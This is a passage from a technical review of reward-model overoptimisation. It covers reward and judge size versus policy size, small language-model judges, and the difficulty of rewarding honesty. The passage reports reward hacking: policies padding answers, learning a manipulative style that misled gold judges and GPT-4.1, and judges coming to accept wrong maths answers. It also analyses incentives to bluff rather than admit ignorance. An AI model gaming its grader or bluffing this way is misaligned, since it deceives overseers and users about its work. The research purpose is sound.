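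*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes a formula based on a simple model of the problem. There is a large pool of possible answers, whose true qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most K nats from its starting point. The paper proves that the average improvement in quality is at most

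σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. Moving the policy K nats is roughly like choosing the best of e^K answers, so it can improve answers by at most about √(2K) standard deviations. The comparisons set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, where p is the fraction that do. The developer knows nothing about the quality of other answers, so choosing among them brings no improvement on average. This limits the improvement to about √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations. The lower of the two limits applies.

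Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and p is 0.01. About 6,000 of the compared answers could suit a given prompt, and ln 6,000 is 8.7. Moving the policy up to 8.7 nats from its starting point can bring real improvement of up to 4.2 standard deviations. Beyond that, the labels can't support further improvement, and the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 2.3 nats, to 11, and the maximum improvement by 12%.

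The paper also proves that when K and the amount of data are large, a suitable choice of comparisons and reward model can come within a factor of about √2 of the maximum. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to how improvement grows, but it does not give an exact stopping point.

To test the formula, the researchers had reward models of 0.6B to 4B parameters select from 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each model reached. This peak score grew in line with the square root of ln M. For the 0.6B model, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation and a formula with plain ln M explained 99.0%, so it is unclear from that model's results which formula is better. For the larger models, the square-root formula predicted the peak significantly better. It also still fit when random noise flipped about a third of the labels.

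The formula contains no term for reward-model size. It limits how much any method could extract from the comparisons, and a small reward model may extract less. A real reward model can also use knowledge from before its preference training to judge answers unlike any in the comparisons. The theory represents this only crudely, through p. The experiments used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the advice to let a policy move further only in step with the logarithm of the amount of data is untested in a real training run.

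### Larger reward models in real training runs

A developer training a real policy has no gold judge, so they have to look for overoptimisation in benchmark results and in the policy's answers. NVIDIA did this for *Nemotron-Cascade*, training the same 7B policy against scalar reward models of 7B to 72B built from the Qwen2.5 series.

The reward models' scores on the original RewardBench differed little, from 92.0 for the 7B model to 95.2 for the 72B one, but the policies trained with them differed more. The policy trained with the 72B reward model did best on Arena-Hard after a statistical correction for style, which separates the content of an answer from features such as length. The policy trained with the 7B reward model had a large gap between its corrected and uncorrected scores because, as the training curves showed, it was raising its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length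 stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model.

The choice of reward model also affected skills that this stage of training did not target. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was about 3% higher with the 72B reward model than with the 7B one. Results on coding tests differed by less than 1%.

Training against the 7B reward model was also less stable. With a standard set-up that included a KL penalty, it lasted about 350 steps before collapsing. NVIDIA extended this to 550 steps by weighting every answer equally instead of every token, which had given long answers more influence. Reward shaping extended it to 950 steps. The shaping converts each score into its number of standard deviations from the average for that prompt, then applies the tanh function, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. A score one standard deviation above average becomes 0.76 and a score three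 above becomes 0.995, so an extreme score can't dominate an update.

Longer training didn't clearly produce a better policy. The table shows the best checkpoint from each run.

| Set-up with the 7B reward model | Step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Equal weight per answer | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| Equal weight and reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

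From the second run to the third, the ordinary Arena-Hard score rose by 2.1 points while the corrected score fell by 0.8. These differences are small, but they fit the earlier sign that the policy was improving its style more than its content. Training with the 72B reward model required none of these measures.

In NVIDIA's experiment, even the smallest reward model was as large as the policy. The results show a benefit from using a reward model larger than the policy, but only suggest what would happen with a smaller one.

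The benefit of a larger reward model can also depend on the task. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 9B policy against 9B and 32B reward models that had learned from the same data. During training, the policy wrote either 4 or 16 answers to each prompt. The table shows results on tests of mathematics (MATH and GSM8K), science (GPQA), coding (LiveCodeBench) and general knowledge (MMLU).

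| Reward model | Answers per prompt | MATH | GSM8K | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before this training* | | 48.2 | 85.3 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 71.4 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 85.0 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 71.0 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 86.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 70.4 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 85.5 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 71.1 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 87.2 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 69.4 |

The policy trained with the 32B reward model scored higher than the one trained with the 9B model on all four reasoning tests, but slightly lower on MMLU. Its average advantage across the five tests was 1.2 points with 4 answers per prompt and about half that with 16, so extra sampling made up for part of the difference in reward-model size. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the policy trained with the 9B reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the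 preference labels. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because reasoning problems have definite correct answers and chat preferences do not.

In these runs, the proxy reward rose steadily throughout training, while scores on most reasoning tests improved quickly and then levelled off. Using the reward models to select answers with best-of-n improved the results much more than using them to train the policy with PPO.

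Size is also a poor guide to how well reward models from different families resist exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight scalar reward models, from 0.6B to 20B parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other was written to exploit a known weakness. The models scored the good answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time, and the 20B model did worse than a 3B and an 8B model on most types of attack.

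A small reward model can improve a much larger policy if a reference answer makes its task easier. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, built reward models of 1.8B and 7B that compare each answer with a reference answer people prefer. They first trained the models to recognise when two answers came from the same language model, which needs no human labels, and then fine-tuned them on human rankings. This method raised a 32B policy's average on 20 benchmarks from 64.5% to 70.5%. The 7B reward model also beat a 72B one by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests. The reference answer supplies knowledge that the small model may lack, so these results don't show that it could judge the policy without one.

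### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy and a 6B policy against the same 12M reward model. To their surprise, the 6B policy did not overoptimise more, though it had 500 times as many parameters as the reward model. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The 6B policy started with better answers, gained less from training, and moved less from its starting point in the same number of training steps. A 3B reward model gave similar results.

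Gao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Both policies had learned to imitate the same human-written answers, and the larger one did so more accurately. Training then shifts probability towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the larger policy is only better at imitation, it need not optimize harder against the reward model.

This is weak evidence that a small reward model can judge a much more capable policy. Two policy sizes can't establish a trend, particularly when they differ only by a factor of five. The gold judge was also no larger than the 6B policy, and all the models came from the GPT-3 series. If the larger policy wrote a convincing false claim that neither the reward model nor the gold judge could detect, both would score it highly and the experiment would record an improvement. The gold judge did make mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge.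 Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that their laws may not hold for models that can.

Larger policies also gained less in later experiments. Hou and colleagues found that, with a fixed 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B one. Gains still shrank as the policy grew when they used a 200B reward model, so having a reward model smaller than the policy can't be the whole explanation. Larger policies start with higher scores and have less room to improve.

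A newer study also gives some support to the finding on overoptimisation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 7B, 14B and 32B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. At intervals, they measured the share of newly credited criteria for which three frontier models all rejected the credit. This share started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policies. The policies ended with similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, but the larger ones scored higher with the frontier models, so they were better even though their new gains were as likely to be false as the smallest policy's.

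Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, surveys how safety problems change as models grow and finds mixed results for overoptimisation. The survey includes the 2022 experiment and a study in which a 6.9B model overoptimised less than a 1B one. But that study used methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, so it is weak evidence about a large policy with a small judge. Another study in the survey found that more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more, reaching a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. Its experiments covered a range of reinforcement-learning environments, and Gao and colleagues note that some showed sudden transitions, which a smooth law would not predict.

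Most comparisons in the survey cover only two to five model sizes. Canale also proves that trends measured on small models can be misleading when a problem has several causes that grow at different rates. Suppose the effort needed to keep a policy safe has two parts that start out equal, one growing as the square root of model size and the other as size to the power 1.5. At first, total effort grows roughly in proportion to size. In a model 100 times larger, the faster-growing part makes up 99% of the effort, and the total grows roughly as size to the power 1.5. If large policies exploit reward models in ways that are rare in small ones, an experiment with 1.2B and 6B policies likewise might not reveal the problem.

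## What happens when a policy is trained against small language-model judges

Most of the overoptimisation experiments so far used scalar reward models. A generative judge can reason before it gives a verdict, which might make a small one harder to exploit. Two experiments from 2026 tested this using Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large gold judge labels the smaller judges' training data and later rates the policies. Both compared reasoning judges with direct judges, which give only a verdict. In one, the direct judges usually produced better policies. In the other, the reasoning judges appeared to produce much better policies, but reading the policies' outputs cast doubt on that result.

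### Stories judged by models of 0.6B to 14B

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, is about creative writing. The gold judge was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of stories by Reddit users. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) had collected the pairs for their benchmark *LitBench* and counted the story with more votes as the better one. On pairs not used in its training, the gold judge picked the story with more votes 79% of the time.

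Raychev and colleagues then had the gold judge label about 22,000 pairs and trained Qwen3 judges of five sizes on the labels. The direct judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning to output A or B. The reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict and were trained with GRPO, which rewarded a correct verdict regardless of the reasoning.

The policies had 0.6B to 8B parameters. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. The researchers dropped pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted and trained the policy on the rest with DPO. The policy wrote new stories throughout training, so it could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Every ten steps, the researchers had the gold judge compare sampled stories and converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. On this scale, a policy with a 100-point lead wins 64% of comparisons,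 and a 400-point lead raises that to 91%.

The table shows seven of the 16 combinations. Each rating is the average over the five best checkpoints in a run, which reduces the effect of a single lucky checkpoint.

| Policy | Judge | Kind of judge | Rating by the gold judge | Step of highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B | Direct | 1645 | 450 |
| 4B | 14B | Direct | 1630 | 430 |
| 4B | 8B | Direct | 1513 | 460 |
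| 4B | 8B | Reasoning | 1488 | 460 |
| 4B | 4B | Direct | 1467 | 420 |
| 4B | 14B | Reasoning | 1437 | 440 |
| 8B | 4B | Reasoning | 1402 | about 130 |

With a 4B policy, results kept improving as the direct judge grew well beyond 4B. But the best result came from an 8B policy trained against a 4B judge. It led second place by only 15 points, which means a 52% chance of winning a comparison, so the two are effectively tied.

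This is encouraging for small judges, but an 8B policy also writes better stories than a 4B one to begin with. The 8B policy was never trained against an 8B or 14B judge, so the experiment can't show how much the small judge held it back. A formula fitted to the 16 results suggests that the small judge did hold it back. With direct judges, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136.

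The best way to divide a fixed number of parameters between the policy and the judge depended on the kind of judge. With direct judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge did better than a 4B policy and an 8B judge (1645 against 1513). With reasoning judges, the 4B policy and 8B judge did better (1488 against 1402).

### Higher static accuracy, worse policies

In seven of eight matched settings, training against the direct judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating, even though the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge's labels more often at every size. A developer choosing by static accuracy would therefore have picked the reasoning judges.

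| Policy | Judge | Lead of the direct judge's policy at its peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. Each setting was trained once, so the intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the gold judge's comparisons, and a second training run could differ by more than the intervals indicate.

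The largest lead was in the setting where the 8B policy was twice the size of the judge. The 8B policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at about step 130 and then got worse, while the 4B policy trained with the same judge peaked at about step 320. With a direct judge the same size as the reasoning judge, the 8B policy was still improving at step 450. Larger policies may find a reasoning judge's weaknesses sooner, but two or three curves are weak evidence for that.

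In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. The gold judge would have preferred the final policy's stories to those from step 320 only about 15% of the time. The final policy also rated slightly below a policy whose judge was the same Qwen3 model without any judge training.

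Training a judge for longer can also make it worse for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version.

### Chat answers judged by models of 1.7B to 14B

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Yale used a broad mixture of user requests. They had OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, their gold judge, score answers from 0 to 9, and trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores.

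The direct judges (1.7B to 14B) learned to predict the gold judge's score. The reasoning judges, limited to 8B by compute, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. GRPO training then mainly taught them to format their verdicts properly. Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

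Training against a direct judge always ended in overoptimisation. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Larger direct judges generally delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak in the gold score, in line with the overoptimisation laws for scalar reward models. But even the 14B judge, which was larger than all three policies, didn't prevent the collapse. Adding a KL penalty didn't help at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

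The 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, and ended very high. That included the Llama policy trained against a judge half its size. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, the gold score still declined eventually, though less than with a direct judge of that size.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The policy had got its high gold scores by learning a way of writing that misled the judges, not by giving better answers, and it used the same approach in every answer they read. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about manipulative answers, and several attempts to strengthen it failed.

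The same policy also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. That policy is an 8B model from 2024, and training against an 8B judge did not make it as capable as o3. The Arena-Hard gains that Amazon and NVIDIA reported for the policies described earlier may well be real, but a high score on this kind of benchmark can't establish that by itself.

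### How little agreement predicted

Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each judge's scores matched the gold judge's. On the scale used here, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 14B direct judge scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge 85.9, so the judge whose policies collapsed had the higher static agreement. The table adds four more judges.

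| Judge | How it was trained | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B direct, with written criteria | Gold judge's scores | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B reasoning | Gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | 89.3 | Very high |
| 14B direct | Gold judge's scores | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 8B reasoning | GRPO alone | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B reasoning | Gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | 85.9 | Very high |
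| 4B reasoning | GRPO alone | 85.1 | Collapsed |

The two 4B reasoning judges differ by less than one point, yet one led to very high gold scores and the other to a collapse. Unlike the rest, the two successful judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. The written criteria in the top row also came from the gold judge, but they raised agreement without changing the outcome.

The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge on reasoning the gold judge had written at low, medium and high effort. The resulting judges averaged 43 tokens per verdict at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. More reasoning brought higher agreement (79.9, 86.0 and 89.3) and, on the whole, higher gold scores for the policies. Running the reasoning judges took as many machines as training the policies.

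### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The simplest explanation for the clash is that the reasoning judges were trained differently. In the story experiment, they were trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, and judges that Liu and colleagues trained that way also failed. Only Liu and colleagues tested judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasons. This explanation is an inference from comparing the two experiments, which also differ in their tasks, training algorithms and gold judges.

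Training a judge on verdicts might produce unreliable reasoning, because a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, whereas a model rarely guesses the answer to a maths problem. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH*, such training can therefore reinforce poor reasoning that happened to precede a correct verdict. For example, a judge might earn the full reward for preferring a sympathetic reply to an upset user, even though it chose the reply for its bulleted list, and a policy trained against this judge would learn to write lists.

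*R-Align* measured how often judges reach correct verdicts for unsound reasons. It compared a 14B and a 32B judge that had nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks. An 8B policy kept improving when trained against the 14B judge but collapsed when trained against the 32B one. On one of the benchmarks, 59% of the 32B judge's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the 14B judge. Training the 14B judge further on verdicts alone raised its percentage to 47%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were right lowered the percentage to 29%.

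*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same drift by comparing judges' reasons with those of human experts. Before training, the judge gave about 25% of the experts' reasons. Training on verdicts reduced this to 21%, and the judge increasingly praised one answer without comparing it to the other. Rewarding good reasons as well raised the share to 37%. A policy trained with the resulting judge also scored higher on creative writing, at 69.1 instead of 62.0. These scores come from Arena-Hard, so they deserve some caution.

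Training a judge to imitate another model's reasoning doesn't always help. In *LitBench*, Fein and colleagues taught judges to imitate GPT-4.1's reasons for preferring one story to another, and accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B judge to imitate reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3-32B, and it reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% with GRPO. In both cases the reasons came from a different source than the labels. The gold judge for stories gave only verdicts, so it had no reasoning to imitate.

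The results also fit a less flattering explanation, in which a small judge that learns to reason like the gold judge picks up its blind spots. Answers that mislead the small judge would then tend to mislead the gold judge too, and the experiment would count them as successes. A judge trained by reinforcement alone would have different blind spots, so the gold judge would detect when a policy exploited them. This explanation predicts the misleading answers that Liu and colleagues found.

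It might also explain why the direct judges held up fairly well in one experiment and failed completely in the other. The gold judge was a direct judge from the Qwen3 series in the story experiment and a reasoning model in the chat experiment. In both, the judges most like the gold judge did best. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their gold judge may share preferences with the direct judges, but they did not test this. Other differences could also matter, such as the longer training in the chat experiment.

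A third experiment suggests that how well a judge trains a policy depends on more than its resemblance to the final grader. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5B and 1.7B policies on medical and scientific questions, using 3B and 20B judges that had received no special training. The final grader was gpt-oss-120b, the reasoning model from the chat experiment, but judges that gave the verdict before explaining it still produced the best policies in 12 of 16 settings, compared with only three for judges that explained first.

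Giving the verdict before the explanation helped most clearly with the 3B judge. In one setting, the policy scored 0.346 with the verdict first and 0.302 with the explanation first. Most of the other differences were small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge explains first, an inaccurate explanation can lead it to a wrong verdict. The 3B result fits the idea that reasoning helps a small judge only if the reasoning is good, and that a small judge doesn't reason well by default.

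### When the gold judge is wrong

A gold judge's score measures only what the gold judge prefers. If a policy's gold score falls while its training score rises, the policy has usually found something that only the small judge overrates. If both scores rise, the answers may be better, or they may mislead both judges. The collapses in the chat experiment are therefore stronger evidence than the successes.

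In that experiment, reading the answers settled the matter. gpt-oss-120b was a reasonable choice of gold judge by the usual standards. *R-Align* measured its accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 90.6%, but found that 38% of its correct verdicts on a different benchmark had unsound reasons. Its accuracy on ordinary answers didn't show how it would handle answers from a policy after 1,000 steps of optimisation.

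The question is still open for the story experiment. Fein and colleagues tested a reward model that had also learned from Reddit votes and, at 78%, was almost as accurate as the gold judge. They used it to rank new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then showed people the stories it had ranked best and worst for each prompt. People chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. The preference was weak even though the stories came from opposite ends of the ranking and neither GPT model had been trained against the reward model.

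The trained policies' stories had also become repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line. The gold judge compares only two stories at a time, so it cannot detect that a policy opens nearly all its stories the same way. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the policies in two settings, it preferred the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. The reversal between static accuracy and training value is therefore well supported for this gold judge's preferences, but whether readers would agree is unknown.

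Using problems with known answers avoids this difficulty, because a program can check the policy's answers separately from the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did this when training small policies on school maths problems, using direct judges that saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. The table shows the results for a 1.5B policy that initially solved 61% of the test problems. The true negative rates are for answers the policy wrote during training. Each judge's cut-off was set to accept 80% of correct answers at the start of training.

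| Source of the reward | Problems solved after 150 steps | True negative rate at the start | True negative rate late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B judge (Qwen3) | 47% | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 1.5B judge (Qwen2.5) | 43% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 3B judge (Qwen2.5) | 59% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 7B judge (Qwen2.5) | 61% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Answer key | 65% | | |

The two smallest judges eventually accepted nearly every wrong answer, and the policy got much worse at maths. Even the 7B judge, almost five times the policy's size, produced no improvement, although the same training with an answer key did. Late in training, the 7B judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Some of those answers looked plausible. One solution was correct up to the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

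Wang also asked whether the capability gap between judge and policy matters, or only the judge's own ability. Across 12 judge-policy combinations, a judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted how badly the policy would exploit it, while the capability gap did not clearly do so. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the two statistically. The 0.6B judge, the only one smaller than its policy, fared about the same as the 1.5B judge. It could solve 58.5% of the problems itself, almost as many as the policy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy is far more capable than its judge.

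## Why honesty is harder to judge than quality

A grader can use an answer key to check whether a policy's answer is true, but not whether the policy believed it. Truthfulness is saying what is true, while honesty is saying what one believes, and a policy can do either without the other. For example, a policy that wrongly believes lightning can't strike the same place twice would be truthful but dishonest if it told a user that it can.

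| Policy's belief | Policy's answer | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can | "It can" | Yes | Yes |
| It can't | "It can't" | No | Yes |
| It can't | "It can" | Yes | No |
| It can | "It can't" | No | No |

A policy might give an answer it doesn't believe, either a true one because raters rewarded it in training or a false one because the user or the judge believes it.

### The same answer from different beliefs

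A reward model normally computes its score from the prompt and the answer alone, so it can't tell from a single answer whether the policy believes what it wrote. If two policies give the same answer to the same prompt and only one believes it, the reward model receives the same input both times and gives the same score. A larger reward model might score the answer differently, but it would still give both policies the same score. Having a generative judge write out its reasoning doesn't help, because it reasons from the same text.

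Such a judge can learn, at most, how often answers like this one are honest. If 95% of them are, the judge can call them all honest and be right 95% of the time, but it will miss every dishonest one.

This argument assumes that a language model has beliefs that can differ from its statements. For factual questions, researchers often use a practical substitute for belief. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern et al., 2024) asks a model the same question several times and counts how often it is right. When asked to name a dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*, a Llama 2 model answered correctly three times out of ten. If the share of correct answers reaches a chosen threshold, the question counts as known, and the honest response is to answer it. Otherwise the honest response is "I don't know".

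By this definition, "I don't know" is honest only if the model usually gets the question wrong, and a judge that sees only the answer can't tell whether it does. The definition is also imperfect. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten probably believes it, but Yang and colleagues would count the question as unknown and the sincere answer as dishonest.

Rewarding truth encourages honesty when the judge can check the answer, because a policy whose beliefs are mostly accurate earns most of its reward by reporting them. The incentive reverses when the policy correctly believes that a claim is false but the judge rates it as true, because repeating the judge's mistake then earns more reward than correcting it. Such cases become more common as the capability gap grows.

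### What a judge can check from text

A judge can check truth as far as its knowledge goes. For example, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned a 6.7B version of GPT-3 to label answers true or false for their 2021 benchmark *TruthfulQA*, whose questions invite common misconceptions. It agreed with human verdicts 90% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written the answers. Some of those answers came from the 175B GPT-3, so a small judge could assess a much larger model. But the judge's training data included reference answers to the same questions, and nobody trained a policy against it. It also measured only truth, so it would mark a sincerely held myth as false and an insincere refusal to comment as acceptable.

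More recent tests of honesty often measure something similar. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that scores honesty from 1 to 5 by comparing an answer's confidence with its correctness. "I don't know" and a confident answer with minor errors both get 3. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, so a policy that gave such an answer would get the lowest score even if it sincerely believed it.

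A judge that reads several answers can also check them for consistency. If a policy tells one user that a tax cut raised revenue and tells another that it didn't, depending on which answer the user hoped for, at least one of the answers is probably insincere. But a policy can pass this test by telling the same lie every time, and an honest policy can fail it if its beliefs are inconsistent.

Over many answers, the judge can check calibration, which is whether the policy's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the stated confidence is 80% for each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct. This check depends on the judge recognising wrong answers. Suppose only 60 of the 100 are correct, and the judge accepts all 60 but catches only 17% of the 40 wrong ones, the rate measured earlier when Qwen2.5-72B judged a stronger model's maths. It will accept about 93 answers, so a policy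 whose stated confidence is always 93% will look well calibrated.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose a policy can tell exactly which 70 of its 100 answers are right. It could claim 70% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated while hiding which ones to trust. Some researchers avoid this problem by using the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This policy would receive an average penalty of 0.21 per answer for claiming 70% every time, and no penalty for reporting its real confidence.

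### Guessing what the policy believes

A judge might be able to guess the policy's beliefs without seeing them, because models trained on similar data know many of the same things. If almost every model of a certain size can name the capital of France, a judge can infer that a policy of that size is being dishonest when it claims not to know. Checking facts alone would miss this, because "I don't know" makes no claim about what the capital is.

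The judge's guess about what the policy knows is least reliable where it matters most, on things the policy knows and the judge doesn't. Among the Skywork models described earlier, the 0.6B reward model scored 22 points lower on factuality than the 8B one. A 0.6B judge that relied on its own knowledge to guess what a larger policy knows would often mistake the policy's knowledge for bluffing.

An experiment in *One Bias After Another* points to the same problem. Reward models tend to give lower scores to hedged answers, which express doubt, and the researchers partly corrected this by removing one direction from the models' internal activity. Afterwards, each reward model scored the direct answer higher on questions where it had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and the hedged answer higher on questions where it had not. That is useful if the policy and the reward model get roughly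 the same questions right, but a policy that gets many more right would learn to hedge on questions that only the reward model gets wrong.

Models of similar overall ability can also know different facts. Yoav Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) discusses training open models to copy the answers of OpenAI's GPT models. An open model learns to make facts up when it is trained to copy a fact it doesn't know, and to claim ignorance when it is trained to copy an abstention on a question it could answer. A judge that assumed the policy knew the same facts it did would give the wrong reward in both cases.

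A copy of the policy might be the best judge of what the policy believes, as when DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers, but a copy isn't smaller and shares the policy's misconceptions. Asking the policy the same question repeatedly, as Yang and colleagues do, would give a smaller judge some evidence of the policy's beliefs. This method works only while the policy answers sincerely, because a policy that has learned to bluff may give the same bluff every time.

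### How missed errors reward guessing

A policy that is unsure of an answer can guess or answer "I don't know." Which earns more reward on average depends on how often the judge catches errors. Suppose an answer earns 1 if the judge accepts it and −c if the judge rejects it, while "I don't know" earns 0. Let p be the chance that the policy's best guess is right and t the judge's true negative rate. For simplicity, assume the judge accepts every correct answer.

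A wrong answer then earns 1 with probability 1 − t and −c with probability t. Its average reward is

(1 − t) − t × c = −k, where k = t(1 + c) − 1

A guess is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so it earns p − (1 − p) × k on average. This is more than the 0 for "I don't know" when

p > k / (1 + k)

If k is negative, even a wrong answer gets a higher average reward than admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy. The table shows the threshold for a penalty of 1 at several true negative rates. Qwen2.5-72B had a rate of 0.68 when it judged a weaker model's maths and 0.17 when it judged a stronger model's. The last column gives the penalty that would restore the threshold of a perfect judge.

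| True negative rate | Guessing pays (c = 1) if the chance of being right exceeds | Penalty needed for a threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 44% | 1.2 |
| 0.68 | 26% | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 3.0 |
| 0.17 | Always pays | 10.8 |

If a policy has a 30% chance of being right, a guess would earn it an average reward of −0.40 with a perfect judge, 0.05 with a judge that catches 68% of errors, and 0.76 with one that catches 17%.

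Guessing isn't dishonest if the policy admits that it is guessing. But the Brier score, which is meant to encourage such admissions, also stops working when the judge misses errors. The policy then minimises its average penalty by stating as its confidence the chance that the judge will accept the answer, 1 − t(1 − p). A policy that is 50% sure would learn to claim 66% with the better judge and about 92% with the worse one.

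A threshold of 50% requires k to equal 1, so the correct penalty is c = 2/t − 1. The developer therefore has to know t, the share of the policy's errors that the judge catches, and t varies by subject. Suppose a judge catches 90% of errors in arithmetic and 30% in history. If the developer uses the average of 60%, the penalty will be 2.33. The policy will then answer arithmetic questions only when it is more than 67% sure, but it will answer any history question it has some chance of getting right.

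The rate also changes during training. In Wang's school maths experiment, the 7B judge caught 78% of the policy's wrong answers at the start and 46% late in training. If the penalty had been chosen for the starting rate, the threshold would have fallen from 50% to 15%. The policy in that experiment could not abstain, so these thresholds only illustrate how quickly a well-chosen penalty can become too small.

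High penalties also cause problems when the judge sometimes rejects correct answers. With a penalty of 10.8, a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers raises the confidence the policy needs before answering from 50% to 71%, so the policy learns to claim ignorance about things it probably knows.

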